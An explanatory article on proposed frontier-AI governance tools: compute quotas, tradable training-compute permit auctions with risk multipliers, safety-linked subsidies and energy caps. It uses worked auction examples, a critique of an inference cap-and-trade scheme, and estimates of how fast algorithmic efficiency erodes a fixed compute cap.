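# Compute quotas, safety-linked subsidies and energy caps for frontier AI

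## What are compute quotas, safety-linked subsidies and energy caps?

Compute quotas, safety-linked subsidies and energy caps are tools governments could use to influence how companies build the most powerful AI systems. A compute quota is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer, a country or all developers together may use or buy in a given period. A safety-linked subsidy is money, discounted computing power or another benefit that a developer receives for showing specified safety properties. An energy cap limits the electricity that a company may use to train a system, or the power that one site may draw. Governments have used similar tools against pollution, and much of the thinking about using them for AI draws on that experience. The tools are aimed mainly at frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability of the time.

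### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. People measure it in chips or in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the compute used for a model to the distance a car has travelled, so a chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

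*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) puts the largest training runs close to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 30,000 years to finish such a run, so developers link tens of thousands of chips together.

A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds in data, and software adjusts the model's internal numbers until it does its task well. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Each answer uses very little compute, but there are a great many of them. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a company handling 2.5 billion prompts a day, their figure for OpenAI, uses around 10^27 FLOP a year on inference, about as much as one of the largest training runs. A limit on training therefore leaves out a large part of what the chips do, while a limit on all compute also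 covers ordinary customers' questions. Training and inference have also become harder to separate, because developers now run finished models internally as agents that help build the next ones.

### Why compute is a candidate for regulation

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for regulating AI through compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The nineteen researchers came from universities, non-profits and industry, and some worked at OpenAI. They begin by noting that AI developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Compute strongly affects how good the resulting model is. The amount behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and developers kept paying for more because larger runs reliably produced better models.

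Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it governable. It is detectable, since a large cluster of AI chips fills an industrial building, can cost billions of dollars and draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it and two users can't use the same computing power at once, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they run. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine TSMC depended on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market in designing processors for AI data centres. They rate compute "high" on all four properties and rate no other input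 "high" on any.

This is a fairly strong argument that governments *could* regulate compute, but a weaker one that they would target the right things. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, finding a data centre doesn't reveal which models run inside it; learning that requires reporting or inspection. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute and money a developer needs to reach a given ability, so a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Some specialised systems never needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Heim and colleagues conclude that controls on compute suit risks from a small number of very large models, but are poorly suited to other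 risks.

### What each tool looks like

A compute quota can take different forms. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph gives the example of a regulator that caps the total compute all developers may use for high-stakes training runs and requires them to hold tradable permits for their share. The regulator might auction the permits, and a developer with weaker safeguards would need more of them for the same run. Sastry and colleagues discuss a cruder quota, which limits how many AI chips manufacturers may produce each year.

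Other proposals fix how a company divides its own compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, that frontier companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving outside customers and 25% to published safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Such a rule doesn't cap total compute, so a company that doubles its chips also doubles the compute it may use for new capabilities.

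Under a safety-linked subsidy, a government might sell a developer time on a public supercomputer at a reduced price once outside evaluators confirm that its safeguards meet a standard. Bornstein and Bedi mention a variant in which the developer pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if the model has caused no safety problems after a set period.

An energy cap might legally limit each training run to a stated number of gigawatt-hours. Energy use is easy to measure because utilities already meter electricity. But it is a less direct measure of capability than compute, since each generation of more efficient chips would allow more FLOP under the same cap.

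### Quotas and thresholds

A compute quota is easy to confuse with a compute threshold, partly because both are expressed in FLOP. A quota limits how much compute a developer may use, while a threshold sets the size of training run above which duties begin, such as notifying the government of the run or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A developer who meets those duties can train as large a model as it can afford. Pistillo and colleagues describe a threshold as a filter, a low-cost first way to identify models that deserve a closer look.

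Thresholds are the part of this subject that has become law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to notify the government before training a model with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of safety tests; President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, and the European Union adopted its AI Act, which has a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. California then enacted a milder law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed in September 2025. According to a California Assembly analysis of that bill, a developer that merely reaches the compute threshold has to publish a high-level transparency report, with no particular standard for what it must disclose. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws, and the American Enterprise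 Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which rations compute.

One law can use a threshold to determine which companies it covers and a quota to limit what those companies do.

### The economic reasoning

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI, along with more familiar ones such as higher electricity bills for people who live near data centres. A company responsible for a catastrophe would pay only a small part of the damage.

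Suppose, for illustration, that a training run would earn its developer $2 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the run is a net loss for society, ignoring what customers would gain from the model. But the developer can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500 billion, its expected loss from a disaster is only $0.5 billion, so it goes ahead.

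A regulator could tax the run by more than $1.5 billion, set a quota too small to allow it, or subsidize the safer choice. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of disaster to one in ten thousand. The world's expected loss falls by $4.5 billion, but the developer's falls by only $0.45 billion, so the developer won't buy the safeguard unless somebody contributes at least $0.55 billion. With the safeguard, the run produces a net gain of $0.5 billion, which a flat prohibition would forgo. This is roughly why Christoph wants permit requirements to fall as safeguards improve, so that the developer has its own reason to pay for them.

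The law usually makes companies pay after something goes wrong, but Heim and colleagues argue that controls in advance make sense where the harm is so large that nobody could compensate for it afterwards. Competition adds to the problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom that makes the risks more acute. Building a system safely may cost more or make it perform worse, a burden that some researchers call a safety tax. A company that takes on this burden alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

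The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but there are no agreed estimates of how likely a given training run is to end in disaster, or of how far a given safeguard lowers that risk. The comparison with pollution is also flawed, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate whoever emits it, while the same 10^26 FLOP could produce a harmless model or a dangerous one. Christoph, who favours permits, concedes that "compute is not harm". A tax or quota on compute therefore corrects the externality only to the extent that larger runs are riskier.

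### What the proposals are for

Proponents of these tools have different aims. Amodei and the AI Futures Project want to slow development so that work on preventing harm has time to catch up. Christoph mainly wants to increase safety effort by making carelessness expensive. Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances of computing operations (FLOP) to save energy and spread access, since a university or small firm that used few operations could earn money from its efficiency.

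These aims can conflict, most clearly over efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi admire the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which US export rules had cut off from the best chips. It found ways to get more out of the hardware it had, and in their account it matched the leading models at a fraction of the cost. That is a success if the aim is to save electricity, but it would be a failure for a regulator who limited compute to hold capabilities back.

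Access causes a similar conflict. Sastry and colleagues expect a limit on chip production to raise the price of compute, which would most hurt users who already struggle to afford it. Cheap public compute for universities spreads access but adds to total AI development, and Sastry and colleagues want oversight of those projects too. The AI Futures Project's customer share would slow research but save little or no electricity, because the chips would keep running for customers. A permit scheme that rewards good safeguards could let a careful company train a larger model, which may satisfy someone who wants safety effort but probably not someone who wants a slowdown. Whether a compute quota works therefore depends on what it is for.

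### What exists in December 2026

No country appears to limit the electricity that a single training run may use. Governments have instead changed the terms on which data centres buy power. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Ohio, a regulator's tariff makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to twelve years, even if they use less. These measures charge for electricity or reserved capacity whether the chips are training a frontier model or doing something else.

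Governments commonly subsidise compute, usually to widen access to it. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have programmes that give researchers or smaller organisations computing time they couldn't afford at market rates. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, according to *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. No government seems to pay frontier developers for demonstrated safety.

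In January 2025 the United States published quotas on the number of AI chips that many countries could import, but it dropped them that May, before companies had to comply. No law yet limits how much compute a frontier developer may use for its own research, though California may become the first place to have one. On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker and the state's attorney general presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), its main provision would bar the largest developers from using more than a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development from 1 April 2027. This includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill covers companies that have spent over $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. From July 2027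 a state office could also set a minimum amount of compute for safety.

The bill's effect depends almost entirely on a percentage that its drafters have not yet filled in. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but even they call a delay of about a year "quite optimistic". Mowshowitz (2026) also endorses SB 27 in *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of the new California bills, and notes that a separate bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. Some in the industry are asking for legislation of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a possible law setting speed limits on self-improving AI and describes first steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

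White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislature begins the main work of its new session on 4 January 2027. A bipartisan draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft may conflict with some of California's proposals. Nobody had formally introduced the draft when the California bills appeared.

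## How would an auction of training compute work?

In an auction of training compute, a regulator would set one total for all developers, who would bid for shares of it. California's SB 27 would instead hold each large developer to a percentage of its own compute. No government appears to have sold rights to train AI models, so people who propose such auctions borrow heavily from carbon markets, where companies buy and trade rights to emit carbon dioxide.

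Christoph, an economist and fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposed tradable permits of this kind in a February 2026 article. A risk multiplier, informed by independent evaluations of a developer, raises or lowers the number of permits the developer needs per unit of compute. Random audits and escalating penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion. The article doesn't specify the size of the cap, the values of the multipliers or the auction format, so these details have to come from carbon markets and auction theory.

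### Defining and issuing the permits

The regulator first has to define which training runs the scheme covers. Christoph would use a compute threshold together with other signs of capability. A permit scheme could adopt the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but crossing a threshold costs more when it means having to buy permits. If a permit for 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million, a run just above 10^25 FLOP needs about $7 million in permits, while a run just below it needs none. With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the jump would be $70 million. A regulator could soften the jump by charging only for the compute above the threshold.

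The auction also needs a rule for which compute counts towards a training run. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* start from every computation whose results affect a model's output. Under a rule that broad, a developer that trained a new model on an older model's answers would also have to count some of the older model's compute. A narrower rule would be easier to audit but would understate the compute used to produce such a model.

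A more basic objection to this step is that training compute, though easy to measure, is a poor guide to risk. For that reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that regulators shouldn't use it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. A permit scheme with no other rules would use compute in roughly that way, since anyone with enough permits could train anything. Christoph partly accepts the point and treats permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular uses.

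After setting the total, the regulator divides it into permits. Cramton and Kerr (2002), in *Tradeable Carbon Permit Auctions*, recommend that all carbon permits be identical, so that any buyer can use any permit, and that governments sell some of them years before they become valid, so that firms can plan. They would also require refineries, pipelines and coal plants to hold permits, instead of everyone who burns fuel, so that there are fewer firms to supervise. Christoph puts the duty to hold permits on AI developers, but a regulator could similarly put it on data-centre operators, which already record chip use for billing.

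### Auctions, grandfathering and benchmarks

The regulator can sell the permits or give them away. Giving them away in proportion to past use is called grandfathering. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, company *i* receives A_i = γ × H_i, where H_i is its use in some earlier period and γ is a fraction below one. With γ at 0.8, a developer that used 6 × 10^26 FLOP last year would get permits for 4.8 × 10^26. This is easy to calculate and popular with existing companies, but it gives the most permits to whoever trained the most before the rules began, and fewer to a developer that had held back for safety reasons.

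Benchmarking is another way to give permits away. The regulator decides how many permits a company gets by multiplying its output by a standard amount of pollution per unit. The EU bases this standard on the cleanest 10% of plants making a given product, such as hydrogen or ammonia, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). A plant that emits more than the standard per tonne of hydrogen has to buy permits for the difference. ICAP, an international forum on emissions trading, considers the main advantage to be that permits no longer depend on a company's own past emissions, so a company doesn't get fewer permits for cutting its emissions. Benchmarking is difficult to apply to training compute because a training run produces one model, and nobody has agreed on a unit for measuring that output.

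Cramton and Kerr argue strongly for auctioning carbon permits instead of giving them away. The price of a permit depends on the cap and on how much companies want to emit, and neither changes if the government gives the permits away. Energy companies would raise prices by the same amount in both cases, because a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. The free permits are therefore a gift to the companies. Cramton and Kerr point to mobile-phone licences, which the US government gave away in the 1980s without customers getting lower prices. They also cite an estimate that raising a dollar through ordinary taxes costs society $1.30, so replacing taxes with auction revenue saves money.

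Most of this reasoning carries over to compute, but the argument about innovation may not. Cramton and Kerr expect auctions to encourage innovation because new technology lets firms emit less, which lowers the permit price. A lower price benefits firms that buy permits and hurts firms that already own them. But a better training algorithm makes each FLOP more useful, so it may not reduce demand for compute, and developers might bid more for permits than before.

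### A worked example

In a hypothetical auction, a regulator sells ten permits for 10^26 FLOP each. Together they cover 10^27 FLOP, about as much as one of today's largest training runs. Three developers submit sealed bids. A bids $90 million each for six permits, B bids $70 million each for five, and C bids $40 million each for three.

The regulator ranks the bids from highest to lowest and hands out permits until they run out. A gets 6 and B gets the remaining 4. B's fifth bid and all of C's lose. Every winner pays the same price for each permit, the highest losing bid, which is B's fifth at $70 million.

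| Developer | Units wanted | Bid per unit | Permits won | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $90m | 6 | $420m |
| B | 5 | $70m | 4 | $280m |
| C | 3 | $40m | 0 | $0 |

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a carbon market run by a group of US states, uses this pricing rule, according to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *RGGI Auctions*. The EU's rule is slightly different. *Auction Design*, a page by EEX, the exchange that runs EU auctions, explains that the price is the bid at which total demand reaches the number of permits for sale, which makes it the lowest winning bid. In the example, both rules give $70 million. If B had wanted only four units, the EU's rule would still give $70 million, but RGGI's would give $40 million, because C's bid would then be the highest losing one.

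The example assumes that four permits are worth four-fifths as much to B as five. That may be wrong, since a developer who has planned a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP might have little use for four-fifths of it. If A and B each had no use for less than their full amounts, the most valuable allocation would give six permits to A and three to C, leaving one unsold. Auctioneers handle this problem with combinatorial auctions, in which bidders can make an offer for a whole package.

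*The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) reports that the auction theorist Paul Milgrom's company and an exchange operator planned to sell chip time this way, because buyers care which chips they get and whether they can use them without interruption. Those auctions would sell compute itself, whereas a permit only gives its holder the legal right to use compute, and the holder still has to own or rent the chips. Permits are simpler to sell because each one covers the same number of FLOP, but package bids could still help developers that need a minimum amount.

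### Adding risk multipliers

Now suppose evaluators give A a risk multiplier of 1.5 because its safeguards are weak, B a multiplier of 0.8 because its safeguards are strong, and C a multiplier of 1. A needs 1.5 permits for each unit of compute. A unit is still worth $90 million to A, so a permit is worth $90 million ÷ 1.5 = $60 million to it. B needs 0.8 of a permit per unit, so a permit is worth $70 million ÷ 0.8 = $87.5 million to B. A permit is still worth $40 million to C.

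B now outbids A and gets the four permits it needs to run all five of its units. A needs nine permits to run all six of its units but gets only the remaining six permits, which cover four units. The highest losing bid is A's bid for a seventh permit, so the price is $60 million.

| Developer | Multiplier | Bid per permit | Permits won | Units run | Permit cost per unit run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
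| A | 1.5 | $60m | 6 | 4 | $90m |
| B | 0.8 | $87.5m | 4 | 5 | $48m |
| C | 1 | $40m | 0 | 0 | – |

A pays almost twice as much as B for the right to do the same amount of computing. Christoph intends this difference as an incentive to improve safeguards. At a permit price of $60 million, A would save $30 million per unit by cutting its multiplier to 1, or $180 million on six units, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on better safeguards. In this example, its gain would be even larger, because A would then need only six permits and the price would fall to $40 million.

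The cap limits the number of permits, but the total FLOP they cover also depends on the developers' multipliers. The three developers now hold ten permits but run nine units of compute. If all three had a multiplier of 0.8, ten permits would cover 12.5 units, and at 1.5 they would cover about 6.7.

That is fine if the multipliers track danger closely. If B's training is about half as dangerous per FLOP as A's, ten permits represent a roughly constant amount of risk, which is a better thing to cap than FLOP. But if evaluators are too generous, total compute rises by a quarter with no fall in risk per FLOP. Nobody can measure the risk of a training run that precisely, and bank regulators have struggled with the much easier job of weighting loans by risk. A firm limit on frontier training would require a second cap on total FLOP, or a rule that reduces the number of permits when the average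 multiplier falls.

Timing is another difficulty. Developers need to know their multiplier to work out what a permit is worth to them, but the model they plan to train doesn't exist when they bid. So evaluators would have to judge a developer by its security, plans and previous models. The regulator could revise the multiplier after testing the new model, but by then the developer would already have used the compute.

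### The problem of few bidders

When all winners pay the same price, a bidder that wants several permits can sometimes gain by asking for fewer, because its bid for the last permit may set the price it pays for the others. Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) prove in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* that some items generally go to bidders that value them less than others do, whether all winners pay one price or each pays what it bid.

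In the first example, before the multipliers, B could ask for four permits instead of five. It would still win four, but the highest losing bid would be C's $40 million, so B would pay $160 million instead of $280 million. The government's revenue would drop from $700 million to $400 million. A could also lower the price by asking for five permits instead of six. It would give up a permit worth $90 million to it, but it would get the other five at $40 million each, and its total gain would rise from $120 million to $250 million. The sixth permit would go to B, which values it less.

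Cramton and Kerr reasonably dismiss this problem for carbon, since they count more than 1,700 firms that would need permits, and the largest would buy 5.6% of them. An auction of training compute would have only a handful of bidders. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) finds that bidders understate their demand much less when there are more bidders or more items for sale. A regulator can't easily create more frontier developers, but it can offer more items by issuing many small permits.

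Having few bidders also affects the choice of auction format. Cramton and Kerr prefer an ascending clock, in which the auctioneer raises the price and bidders say how many permits they want at each price, until demand no longer exceeds supply. After each round everyone learns the total demand. In the example, C drops out just above $40 million and the total falls to eleven, one more than the number of permits. A and B can then see that if either gives up one permit, the auction will end with the price near $40 million. Three bidders can easily use this information to keep the price down, although it would be harmless among 1,700. Sealed bids seem safer. The European Union chose single-round sealed bids for its own auctions partly to reduce market abuse, and it breaks ties at random so that bidders who might collude can't be sure of the outcome.

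Another option is Vickrey pricing, in which each winner pays what the other bidders would have paid for the permits it took. If A hadn't bid, B would have had a fifth permit worth $70 million and C three permits worth $120 million in total, so A pays $190 million for its six permits. By the same method, B pays $120 million for its four. Neither bidder can gain by understating its demand. But total revenue is only $310 million, and a regulator might find it hard to explain to C why A paid less than $32 million per permit when C had offered $40 million.

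RGGI uses two simpler protections: it sets a reserve price, below which it won't sell, and it limits each group of associated bidders to 25% of the permits in an auction. A reserve price of $60 million would cut B's gain from asking for one fewer permit from $120 million to $40 million. The 25% limit would work badly here because, with three bidders, at least a quarter of the permits would go unsold.

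### Trading and saving permits

After the auction, developers can trade permits. If A finds it needs only five units, it can sell the sixth permit to B for up to $70 million. Trading corrects some of the auction's mistakes and gives developers a reason to give up compute that others value more. Under risk multipliers, a sale also changes total compute. If A sells B six permits, which covered four units for A, they will cover 7.5 units for B.

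Google already runs an internal market for training compute. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes how its teams bid for several hundred thousand chips, using credits that managers hand out. About once a minute, software finds the price for each type of chip at which demand equals supply. Each team gets the number of chips it needs or the number its bid can buy, whichever is smaller. A team may bid only what it could keep paying for two hours, which steadies prices and prevents some kinds of abuse. In a pool of chips under this system, 93% were busy on average, compared with 75% in a pool of similar size that managers divided up in advance.

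That comparison covers one popular type of chip and isn't a controlled experiment, but it is decent evidence that prices can move training compute between users quickly. It is weaker evidence about a public market, because Google owns all the chips, can see what they are doing, and can give more credits to any team it favours. Google also doesn't need to limit total compute. When more chips arrive, the software lowers the price until teams use them.

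Carbon markets usually let companies save unused permits for later years. Cramton and Kerr support this because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that the year of emission hardly matters. Timing could matter a lot for AI. If developers left ten permits unused in each of two years, one company could buy them all, add the third year's ten, and legally train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the annual cap. Algorithms would also have improved, so each saved permit would support a more capable model than when it was issued. Making permits expire after a year would prevent this, though developers would rush to use leftover permits before the deadline. Limiting how many permits one company may save is probably a better compromise.

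### Audits, penalties and revenue

At the end of the period, each developer must show that it held enough permits. The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes how the EU's carbon market checks this each year. Before the year begins, a company gets official approval for its plan to measure emissions. By 31 March of the following year it submits a report that an accredited verifier has checked, and by 30 September it hands in its allowances. A company that falls short pays €100, rising with inflation, for each tonne its allowances don't cover, and the authorities publish its name. Even this system has gaps. OPIS's *EU Commission Failing to Enforce EU ETS Non-Compliance Penalties, FoIs Show* describes a Czech steelworks that failed to pay for about 1.28 million tonnes.

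A compute scheme could copy the routine, using logs of chip use instead of emissions reports. Christoph would audit runs at random rather than police each one as it happens, which makes the size of the penalty important. Suppose auditors examine one run in five and always notice a missing permit. If a permit costs $60 million, a developer who skips it has a one-in-five chance of being fined, so the fine must exceed $300 million per permit for cheating to lose money on average. A fine below the permit price would not deter cheating even if auditors caught every violation, because paying the fine would cost less than buying the permit.

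A company fined for emitting too much carbon one year can make up for it by emitting less the next, but a model trained without permits still exists after its developer has paid the fine. A regulator would probably want the power to stop the developer from using or selling it.

The auctions would raise $700 million in the first example and $600 million in the second. Christoph would spend the revenue on auditors, facilities for evaluating models and other safety work, particularly in countries that lack them. Christoph would also have countries accept each other's audits so that developers don't have to repeat them. The budget for audits would shrink as developers became safer. If all three had a multiplier of 0.8 and permits were divisible, the price would be $50 million and the auction would raise $500 million. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses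 a proposal to sell permits for building compute and pay the proceeds to citizens instead.

### Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for inference

Bornstein and Bedi propose a different permit system, which covers only inference for customers and gives companies their allowances free. They worry that a cap on all AI computing would be unrealistic and would damage research. They also argue that inference brings in most of the revenue and accounts for a disproportionate share of AI's emissions. Leaving out training makes some sense given their aims, but it makes the scheme a poor tool for slowing frontier development. The scheme may also miss much of the energy use. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers.

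Allowances are free because Bornstein and Bedi fear that companies would otherwise move abroad. They reject equal shares, which would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn many of them away. Company *i* instead receives

A_i = O_i × B × C_i.

O_i is the number of FLOP the company uses, perhaps averaged over two years. B is the benchmark, the electric power, expressed in watts, that an efficient company needs per FLOP. C_i is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the regulator can raise if the company runs on clean power or lower if it has broken the rules. If the company needs E_i watts per FLOP, its allowances A_i cover F_i = A_i ÷ E_i FLOP.

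If a company with O = 10 and C = 1 has hardware that meets the benchmark (E = B), its allowances cover 10, the amount it already uses. If the hardware needs 20% less power per FLOP than the benchmark, the allowances cover 12.5, and the company can sell or save the surplus. If the hardware needs 25% more, they cover only 8, and the company has to buy allowances or cut back.

Bornstein and Bedi then set out to prove that trading reduces computation. Let x be the FLOP a company uses on inference in a year. They assume that more FLOP improves performance with diminishing returns, and write the remaining loss as 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each FLOP costs a. The company chooses x to maximise

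u = −1/x^k − ax.

One more FLOP reduces the loss by k/x^(k+1) and costs a. The company stops where the two are equal, which gives x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

With trading, the company can sell any allowances it doesn't use at a price b per FLOP. It will sell all F − x of them, since idle allowances earn nothing, and so it maximises

u = −1/x^k − ax + b(F − x).

Using one more FLOP now costs a + b, because the company also gives up a sale. It stops at x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is lower than before if b is positive. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, use falls from √100 = 10 to √50, or about 7.1, a cut of 29%. The size of the allowance F doesn't affect how much compute the company uses, because it gains bF whatever it does. F does affect profit, and in this example any company with an F above about 8.3 is better off than it was without the scheme.

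### Problems with the proof

The algebra is correct, but the proof takes the permit price b as given and the allowance F as fixed, and neither assumption fits the scheme.

Suppose every company is identical, uses 10 units, and exactly meets the benchmark, so each gets allowances for 10. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.1 and sell the other 2.9, but nobody wants to buy. The price therefore falls to zero, and each company uses 10 again. For use to fall to 7.1, the regulator would have to give each company allowances for only 7.1, and the price would then settle at 0.01. Reducing use requires a tight limit on allowances, which the formula doesn't provide.

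The fixed allowance is the bigger problem. Because O_i is the company's own use of FLOP, a company that computes more this year gets more allowances later. Suppose O is an average of the previous two years and companies discount future money by 10% a year. For a company at the benchmark, one more FLOP today uses up an allowance worth b but earns future allowances worth about 0.87b, so the net cost is only 0.13b. If the price somehow stayed at 0.01, use would fall from 10 to about 9.4 instead of 7.1. For the company that needs 20% less power than the benchmark, one more FLOP earns future allowances worth about 1.08b, which is more than it gives up. That company would raise its use to about 10.5, above the level with no scheme.

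Economists have known about this effect in carbon markets for a long time. Cramton and Kerr note that their argument about prices fails when free permits depend on current output. Rosendahl (2008), in *Incentives and prices in an emissions trading scheme with updating*, finds that companies have less reason to cut emissions, at any given permit price, when their future allowances depend on their recent emissions. In Rosendahl's simulations, the permit price is most likely several times the cost of cutting one more unit, unless the government auctions a significant share of the permits. This high price can make up for the weak incentive if the total number of allowances is fixed, but in Bornstein and Bedi's scheme it isn't. Their regulator adds up what companies use and multiplies by the benchmark, so if every company doubled its inference, the allowances would double too, after a delay. They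 distinguish cap-and-trade from credit programmes, in which total emissions can grow with the industry, and by that definition their scheme is closer to a credit programme.

They expect the benchmark to tighten every year as hardware improves, and say this would reduce the total number of FLOP. That doesn't follow either. If the benchmark and every company's power use per FLOP both fall by half, each company gets half as many watts but can still do the same number of computations.

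The scheme would still reward a company for buying chips that use less power or cooling them more efficiently, which is useful if the aim is to save electricity. It wouldn't reward the efficiency Bornstein and Bedi admire in DeepSeek, because a company that halved the FLOP behind each answer would lose half its future allowances. The EU avoids this problem by counting tonnes of hydrogen produced, whereas FLOP are an input, more like the energy used to make the hydrogen. Counting answers or words produced would be closer to a true benchmark, although companies could then earn allowances by producing longer answers. A regulator could instead fix the total number of allowances in advance and auction at least some of them, but it would then have to decide how much inference the country should be allowed, which Bornstein and Bedi's formula doesn't require.

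## How would a regulator set the cap and the risk weights?

A regulator running an auction of training compute would have to decide how many permits to sell and how much to charge careless developers. Without agreed estimates of the danger, both numbers would start as rough guesses, and they would go out of date as developers got more out of the same compute.

### How fast a fixed cap loosens

The most recent measurements are of the cost of running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just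 after the first model reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

These are prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes only about a 3-fold fall per year to better algorithms. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling because newer models generate much more text for each task. A regulator therefore can't apply the 13-fold figure to a cap counted in FLOP.

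To set a cap on training, a regulator needs to know how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then compares models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of the same generation share data and algorithms, so the differences between them show how much extra compute raises capability. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised a model's score by 0.168. Among the best models from all companies, scores rose by 0.297 a year more than extra compute could explain. Achieving that gain through compute alone would have taken about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

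That estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4-fold, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) offers a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, giving most weight to the efficiency of running models, and gets about 2.5-fold.

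Suppose a regulator caps training at 10^27 FLOP and never changes the cap. The table shows how much compute a developer would need at today's efficiency to match what the cap will allow in later years. The last column shows how low the cap would have to be after three years to keep capability at today's level.

| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Cap needed after 3 years |
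|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 2.5 × 10^27 | 6.3 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| 6× | 6 × 10^27 | 3.6 × 10^28 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| 10× | 10^28 | 10^29 | 10^30 | 10^24 |

A fixed cap would still slow progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year. If efficiency also grows 6-fold a year, the combined increase is 30-fold a year, or 27,000-fold over three years. With compute frozen, the three-year increase is 216-fold. The best models have improved by 0.55 a year on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms alone would give about 0.3. A fixed cap might therefore roughly halve the pace of progress if efficiency kept improving as before.

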